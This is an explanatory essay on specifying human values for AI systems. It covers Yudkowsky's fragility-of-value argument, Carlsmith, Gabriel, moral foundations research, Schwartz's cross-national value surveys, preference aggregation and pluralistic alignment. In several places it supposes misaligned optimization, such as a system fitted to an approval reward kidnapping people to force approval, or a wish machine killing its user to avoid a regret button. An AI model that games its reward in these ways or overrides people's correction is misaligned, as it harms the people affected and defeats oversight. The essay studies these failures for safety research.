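The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that wild environments and animal species are missing from Frankena's list, though Frankena might have said that other entries cover them. Schwartz's list includes protecting nature, but none of its ten values is about being conscious, probably because psychologists would learn little by asking people whether they want to be conscious.

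Yudkowsky argues that the values on Frankena's list don't reduce to each other. A weak system that optimized only for happiness might give people more freedom, because freedom makes them happier. A powerful one could find a more effective way to increase happiness, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness. So even if pursuing one value also promotes another in ordinary life, it may not do so when a system has more options.

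Each entry also needs a long explanation, because every answer depends on something that the earlier answers didn't settle. Arbital describes someone trying to tell an AI system what kind of happiness is worthwhile. The system first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The person instructing the system has to explain that relationships should be real, and then what makes a relationship good.

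The argument that no simple principle generates human values is weaker. Yudkowsky points out that almost no random 1,000-byte string can be compressed to 990 bytes. But human values aren't a random string, since evolution and culture produced them. He concedes that a fairly short program might identify them by re-running whole evolutionary histories, but this would need unrealistic computing power and would mean creating and discarding billions of intelligent species.

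The third part, fragility, comes from his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether it really does either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experiences, so nobody enjoys them. In Arbital's version, a system with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that define a good life might produce none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it.

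These numbers are only illustrative, and Yudkowsky claims only that some omissions would be this bad. The examples with roots and logarithms suggest which ones. Consciousness probably works like a factor in a product, since pleasure and friendship seem worthless if nobody experiences them. A good reputation is more like a term in a sum, since a world without it could still be quite good. Value inventories don't measure this difference, because people filling them in rate how important a value is, not what would remain without it.

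One objection is that a future without human values might be good by some other standard. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a civilisation utterly unlike ours, but that wanting a strange and varied future is itself a human value, which a system that maximised paperclips would lack.

### Do we need to optimise so hard?

Most of the welfare loss in the table comes late in the optimisation. If the system stops when the third value still has 1 unit, the objective has reached 94 per cent of its maximum (with roots), and welfare is only 4 per cent below its best. This is one reason to doubt that an imperfect list must lead to disaster.

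The dispute became more prominent in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) agrees that even minor flaws could be a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes and optimises for them extremely hard, but he thinks developers don't need to build such systems. He thinks an AI system with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He is more confident of this for systems of intermediate ability, which he thinks could help make later ones safe.

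Someone still has to make the system stop optimising, and training may have the opposite effect. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that training a hypothetical AI system that learns in a brain-like way would tend to fit its motives too closely to its reward function, including the function's mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the system might kidnap people and force them to approve.

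Another response is to make the system uncertain about its objective. Suppose it assigns a 50 per cent probability to the third value mattering. To maximise expected welfare with square roots, it gives 4 units to each of the first two values and 1 to the third. If the third value does matter, welfare is 5.00 instead of 4.24. If the system had assigned a probability of 10 per cent, welfare would be 4.44. Uncertainty therefore helps even when the system assigns a low probability to a value mattering, as long as it includes that value among the possibilities.

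Developers could also use constraints. If the system must leave at least 2 units for the third value, it gives 3.5 to each of the others and welfare reaches 5.16, nearly the best possible. To set this constraint, developers must name the value and choose a minimum, but they don't need to know the value's exact weight.

Constraints can also go wrong if the system satisfies them too literally. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, imagines a machine that grants wishes. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. An explosion that threw her out would also satisfy this wish. Users can press a button if they regret a wish, and the machine avoids any future in which someone presses it. A burning beam then kills the user before they can reach the button.

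### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies, which can be combined. The first is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that its objective doesn't mention. Every gain in the objective is then a gain in welfare. If the three values start with 1, 5 and 3 units and the objective lists only the first two, the robot moves to 3, 3 and 3, the best possible split. But if they start with 1, 1 and 7, it can't use the excess in the third, and welfare stays at 4.65. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it would be hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

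The second remedy is to update the objective often. At each update, the person lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the robot makes only small changes before the next update. Welfare is then guaranteed to rise until the most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. This guarantee requires a robot that doesn't waste resources and that lets the person change its objective.

Updating the list repeatedly while keeping unlisted attributes fixed can reach the best outcome. At each update, the person lists the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. If the attributes start at 1, 1 and 7, the first update balances the first and third, giving 4, 1 and 4, and raises welfare from 4.65 to 5.00. The next balances the first and second, giving 2.5, 2.5 and 4, and raises welfare to 5.16. Further updates bring welfare as close to 5.20 as we like. The objective never contains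 more than two attributes, but the person has to know the current sensitivity of all three. An inventory could serve as a checklist for these reviews, but it wouldn't help with a value it omits.

### Learning values from text instead of a list

Arbital's argument is against goals that people write by hand. It doesn't rule out methods in which a system learns values from people or asks about ambiguities, and Yudkowsky himself concludes that complex values require a method of this kind. Language models now learn a great deal about human values from text, including many details that no inventory contains.

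In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that people should be more optimistic because GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, in answers that anyone can read. He thought a later model might therefore adequately replace a hand-written specification of human values. Barnett accepted that this wouldn't make an AI system care about those values, but he thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues had also expected specifying them to be hard.

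Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligent system could predict human judgments. He thinks the hard part is getting something into a system's preferences, not only its predictions, and that the complexity of values makes this harder. In the same discussion, another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random person to ask, since both are simple to program and neither obviously makes a superintelligent system safe. Others answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning.

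Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but better moral judgments alone wouldn't settle this dispute, since both sides expected models to improve. A more relevant test would be to have a system search hard for plans that a model rates highly, then check whether people approve of them. A model can agree with people about ordinary cases and still rate a strange plan highly because of the model's mistakes.

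Barnett's argument does strengthen the case for short lists. When a developer tells a language model to value benevolence, the model interprets the word using what it has learned from a vast amount of text, so the instruction conveys much more than a dictionary definition. This partly answers Arbital's point that every entry needs a long explanation. But the list still doesn't specify how much security to give up for benevolence, and the model may not recognize that a value is missing.

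Yudkowsky adds that the goals he would most want to give a powerful AI system aren't ordinary human values. One is corrigibility, or accepting correction from the people responsible for the system, and another is having little effect on the world beyond the task. Another participant objects that people write about these ideas, so models can learn them from text. But researchers are unlikely to find these goals by asking people about their own guiding principles. The closest entry on Rokeach's list is "obedient", which people rank as a principle for their own lives, not as something they want from a machine.

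## From what people value to what a machine should do

Even when people do want a machine to promote their values, they may be wrong to want it. An argument from an inventory to what an AI system should do has to deal with this possibility. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People hold the values on the list.
2. An AI system should serve the values people hold.
3. Therefore, an AI system should serve the values on the list.

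The conclusion follows from the premises, but an inventory supports only the first. The second is normative, so it needs its own justification. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) explains why in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. People can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe, so neither is enough to establish what ought to be done. He adds that learning from examples doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose whose conduct the system learns from and whether to leave out people who behave unethically.

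### Power and purity

Power is an awkward case for the second premise. It usually ranks last, but people do value it. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report average ratings from teachers in 56 nations, and even a nation two standard deviations below the overall average would have rated power positively. But power includes dominance over other people. An assistant that helped all its users dominate others would have to help their rivals too, and the losers would have good reason to object.

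A system that served values in proportion to their importance would give power little weight, but this doesn't answer the objection to domination. That objection comes from the person who is dominated, and it is just as strong when the other person wants power less. A better reply to this objection is that people's own benevolence and universalism rule out most domination. This may be true, but it means that some values override others, and importance ratings don't include rules about which ones do.

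Purity raises a different difficulty, because people also condemn acts that, as Haidt notes on his website, have no innocent victim to protect. Suppose two people have the same high purity score. One looks after a temple and wants visitors to take off their shoes. The other is a landlord who finds gay couples disgusting and wants an AI system to reject their applications. The landlord may consider what the couples call prejudice a moral conviction.

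The two requests differ in how they affect other people, though the score doesn't distinguish them. Gabriel warns that automatically counting people's preferences about how others live can restrict the freedom of those others. He also considers having AI follow what people would want if they were rational and well informed. That would correct a landlord's false beliefs about gay tenants, but it wouldn't change the request of a landlord who knew all the facts and still wanted them out. A developer could remove purity from the list, but that would also be a normative decision, and it would ignore the temple keeper's reasonable request.

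Gabriel still sees good reasons to use people's moral beliefs. An AI system has to follow some beliefs about value. Shared beliefs help communities cooperate, and a system that followed them would rule out many malicious uses. These reasons support a weaker version of the second premise, that an AI system should take people's values into account.

### Does calling a concern moral give it authority?

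Graham and colleagues call their work on moral foundations "descriptive, not normative". They count purity as a moral concern if people treat it as one, whether or not people should.

Matthew Kugler, John Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi objected to this broad use of "moral" in *Another Look at Moral Foundations Theory* (2014). They pointed out that decades of research had connected loyalty to one's group, obedience and the enforcement of purity with the authoritarian personality. They also found that two traits statistically accounted for the differences between liberals and conservatives: authoritarianism, and social dominance orientation, which is a preference for some groups to rank above others. The website Cognition and Culture discussed their article under the title *Should preferences based on authoritarianism and social dominance be treated as moral?*

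Other results partly support them. *Mapping the Connections between Politics and Morality* (2013) links the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) to right-wing authoritarianism and to the belief that the world is dangerous. But Talaifar and Swann (2019) argue that political orientation alone can't explain support for these foundations, because it also matters how closely people identify with their group. Ballout, Briggs and colleagues (2023) say in *Assessing the relative contribution of Moral Foundation Theory* that earlier findings on how the foundations relate to the two traits are unclear.

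This kind of statistical analysis can't establish that authoritarianism causes the purity judgments. Questionnaires about authoritarianism and about respect for authority also cover similar things, so we should expect their scores to be related. Even if the causal claim is true, it doesn't settle whether the judgments are right, so the critics also need a normative premise. For example, obedience may be justified in an operating theatre even if someone supports it for authoritarian reasons.

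Their worry does apply to a developer who treats the foundations as equal parts of morality. Equal weights give loyalty, authority and purity 60 per cent of the total with the five foundations of the first MFQ, and 50 per cent with the six of the MFQ-2. The share changes only because researchers split fairness in two.

### What people in 63 nations agree on

If everyone had the same priorities, it would matter less whose values a system followed. Schwartz and Bardi found a good deal of agreement when they compared SVS answers from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, teachers in 56 and students in 54, covering 63 nations in all. The table shows the averages for the 13 nations and for two of the narrower groups, adjusted for differences in how people use the scale.

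| Value | 13 nations | Teachers in Singapore | Students in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.67 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 3.97 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.71 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.56 | 4.18 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.60 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 2.91 | 4.52 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
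| Power | 2.35 | 2.47 | 2.67 |

In 83 per cent of the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average across nations. The main exceptions were the Black African teachers and students, and students in Fiji and the Philippines. These groups rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation, at 0.57, though some of these groups also gave less reliable answers.

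Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies teach the values that help them function. Groups need cooperation first, then productive work, then some satisfaction of individual desires. Benevolence serves the first need, while the pursuit of power often undermines it. If they are right, the shared ranking partly reflects which values have kept groups functioning. That is a reason to take the ranking seriously, but a group can function well at outsiders' expense. They also note that universalism may threaten solidarity when groups are in conflict.

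They tentatively attribute the African results to large households with little privacy, where people have to follow common rules to get along. This explanation makes it harder to decide how to respond to a low rating for independence. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities may come to want less. A woman who has never had any privacy might rate independence low for that reason, or because she has considered it and prefers a life closely tied to her family. An assistant given only her score couldn't determine whether to encourage her to live more independently.

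Agreement on a ranking of values also does not resolve particular conflicts. Two families who both put benevolence first may each want the same hospital bed for their own child. Their shared value causes the conflict, because benevolence concerns the people one is close to.

Two groups can also differ widely even when each correlates highly with the average. The Singaporean teachers and the American students each correlate at 0.89 with the average for other nations' teachers or students, but the correlation between their two profiles, calculated from the table, is only about 0.47. Suppose a school is deciding whether an AI system should scan students' private messages for threats. The teachers rate security 0.74 above self-direction, while the students rate self-direction 0.51 above security. Some of this difference is probably between teachers and students rather than between countries,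 but a school has to deal with both teachers and students. Two people with identical scores could also disagree about the scanning because only one of them thinks it would work.

### Averaging people who disagree

When people's priorities differ, the obvious solution is to average them. For example, a town of 100 residents could have enough money to restore a chapel, open an art studio or set up an exam-coaching centre, but only one of the three. In this example, the projects serve tradition, self-direction and achievement respectively, and the residents' ratings measure how much they would like each one.

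| | Tradition | Self-direction | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 residents | 6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 40 residents | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Average | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

Achievement has the highest average rating, although no resident puts it first. Tradition and self-direction have almost equal averages, even though every resident thinks one matters far more than the other. An AI system that followed the averages would choose the coaching centre. This may be an acceptable compromise, since it is everyone's second choice, but a small change in the ratings could change the outcome. If everyone had rated achievement 4.3 instead of 4.5, the system would have chosen to restore the chapel.

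Other rules give different answers, and the town can't tell from the ratings which rule is fair. A majority vote favours the chapel, and so does the Borda count, in which each resident gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. The chapel gets 120 points, the coaching centre 100 and the studio 80. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers, amounts to a Borda count when developers pool many people's judgments. A rule that favours the least satisfied group would choose the coaching centre.

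Weights have the same problem. Schwartz and Bardi counted each nation equally, which is sensible for comparing nations. Their results hardly changed when they weighted world regions equally instead. But if a global objective weighted nations equally, each Estonian would have about a thousand times as much influence as each Chinese person.

The best-known theoretical argument for adding up preferences is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

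*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

Harsanyi gave a separate argument for equal weights, based on what someone would choose if they were equally likely to be anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the assumptions, arguing that a person may have no settled preference between two very different lives, in which case no utility function represents what that person wants. Comparing one person's utility with another's also needs a normative justification that the theory doesn't provide.

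Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that averages can hide discrimination. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope and rate a text 1 for harm, while the ten who do recognise it rate it 5. The average is 1.4, so a system trained on these ratings would learn that the text is almost harmless. They suggest choosing annotators from the people most affected, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The first suggestion makes sense here, because those people are likely to know more about the harm. The second could backfire, because the strongest objection may come from a landlord who doesn't want gay tenants.

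### Fair principles

Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they couldn't expect to convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagree. He considers three ways to find fair principles.

One approach Gabriel discusses is to look for principles that people already endorse for different reasons. His main example is human rights. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents interpreted these terms in different ways,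 and companies had written the largest share of them. People who agree on the word "fairness" can therefore disagree about what it means, as can people who endorse "equality" in a value survey.

Another is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might want it to remain under human control and to benefit the worst off. The veil also deals well with the letting case, because someone who didn't know whether they would be the landlord or a gay tenant would have a strong reason to reject the landlord's request.

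The remaining option is for people to discuss principles and vote on them democratically. This can give a decision legitimacy that a philosopher's argument lacks. However, theorems in social choice theory show that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates some mild, reasonable condition, so someone has to choose which condition to give up.

All three methods depend on normative assumptions, as Gabriel acknowledges. One is that people are free and equal, which people who value hierarchy may not accept. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to current morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. This warning applies to both value surveys and votes.

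### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the standard for its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, which means not assuming it knows what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, letting the user's values develop without manipulation, and refusing to harm others on the user's behalf. On this view, developers should use the preferences they collect to learn what people care about, but should aim for a system that meets the standard.

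They point out that developers already do something similar. Annotators who compare two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness are usually judging them against a standard, not saying which answer would make their own lives better.

For an AI assistant that helps a landlord let a property, the standard might include equal treatment of applicants. The landlord's values could then influence the choice of curtains but not the choice between a gay and a straight couple. A profile of those values helps the assistant serve the landlord within the limits the standard sets.

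Someone still has to write the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate it from a fair starting position, partly because they fear that a single system meant to satisfy all of humanity would become a "tyranny of creator values". They expect people to agree on rules for particular uses more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. When people can't agree, developers could use the norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but a developer's own opinions can easily influence its estimate of those norms. Actually negotiating with tenants' and landlords' groups would be slower, but it would let both groups correct the developer.

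### Keeping several profiles

Another response is to stop looking for one set of values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that training on average preferences treats human differences as noise. They define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
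- A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective it is given.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

If asked how the town should spend its money, the first model would describe the case for each project. The second would recommend the chapel to a resident who values tradition and the studio to one who values self-direction. The third, if it matched the residents' first choices, would recommend the chapel 60 per cent of the time and the studio 40 per cent. This is useful for simulating a vote but odd as advice, since a resident could get a different recommendation by asking again. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) classes this third kind as descriptive, and matching residents' opinions does not settle whether a common opinion should be repeated. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would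 repeat harmful opinions if they were common enough.

The other two kinds also need normative decisions. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or large parts of the population agree with it, and they allow further restrictions such as safety. In a country where many people think it is acceptable for landlords to turn away gay couples, that opinion would count as reasonable unless someone added a restriction. For a steerable model, someone has to decide which perspectives to allow.

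Researchers have made progress on steering models and on getting them to present several perspectives. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method for presenting several perspectives, combined a general model with models of particular communities and used another model to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present these perspectives directly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering methods that adapt a model to a user or group with little context. Kim and colleagues' VALUEFLOW, which steers models towards profiles based on Schwartz's values, is another such method.

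It's harder to check that a model has adopted a profile. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one area, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process. A model can therefore give the expected answers while applying somebody else's values, and the difference may appear only in an unusual case.

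If residents want three projects and there is money for only one, even a model that represented every resident perfectly wouldn't make it possible to build all three. Pluralism works best when people can have different outcomes, such as different advice about their own careers. When one person's choice seriously harms others, people still need a common rule.

### Surveys or developers' guesses?

Leaving surveys out wouldn't make a model neutral. Sorensen and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' views leaned towards those of male, White, American, liberal and wealthy people. Those values came from training data, annotators and developers' decisions, and nobody had chosen them as fair.

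Schwartz and Bardi's results show how developers could use a survey to correct mistaken ideas about what people value. American students ranked achievement second and universalism seventh, but among students in all 54 nations, universalism was third and achievement fourth. A team that shared the American students' priorities and assumed everyone else did too would underestimate how much importance students elsewhere give to the welfare of strangers and to nature. The survey can't show that those students are right, but it gives the team a reason to question its view of what people value.

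So surveys are better evidence than guesses for the argument's first premise, and they can also help with part of the second if researchers change the question. Researchers could ask landlords and tenants what a letting assistant should be allowed to do, and why, much as people interviewed for the moral graph are asked what a chatbot should consider. Their answers could still be unjust, but they would address the question the developer has to decide.
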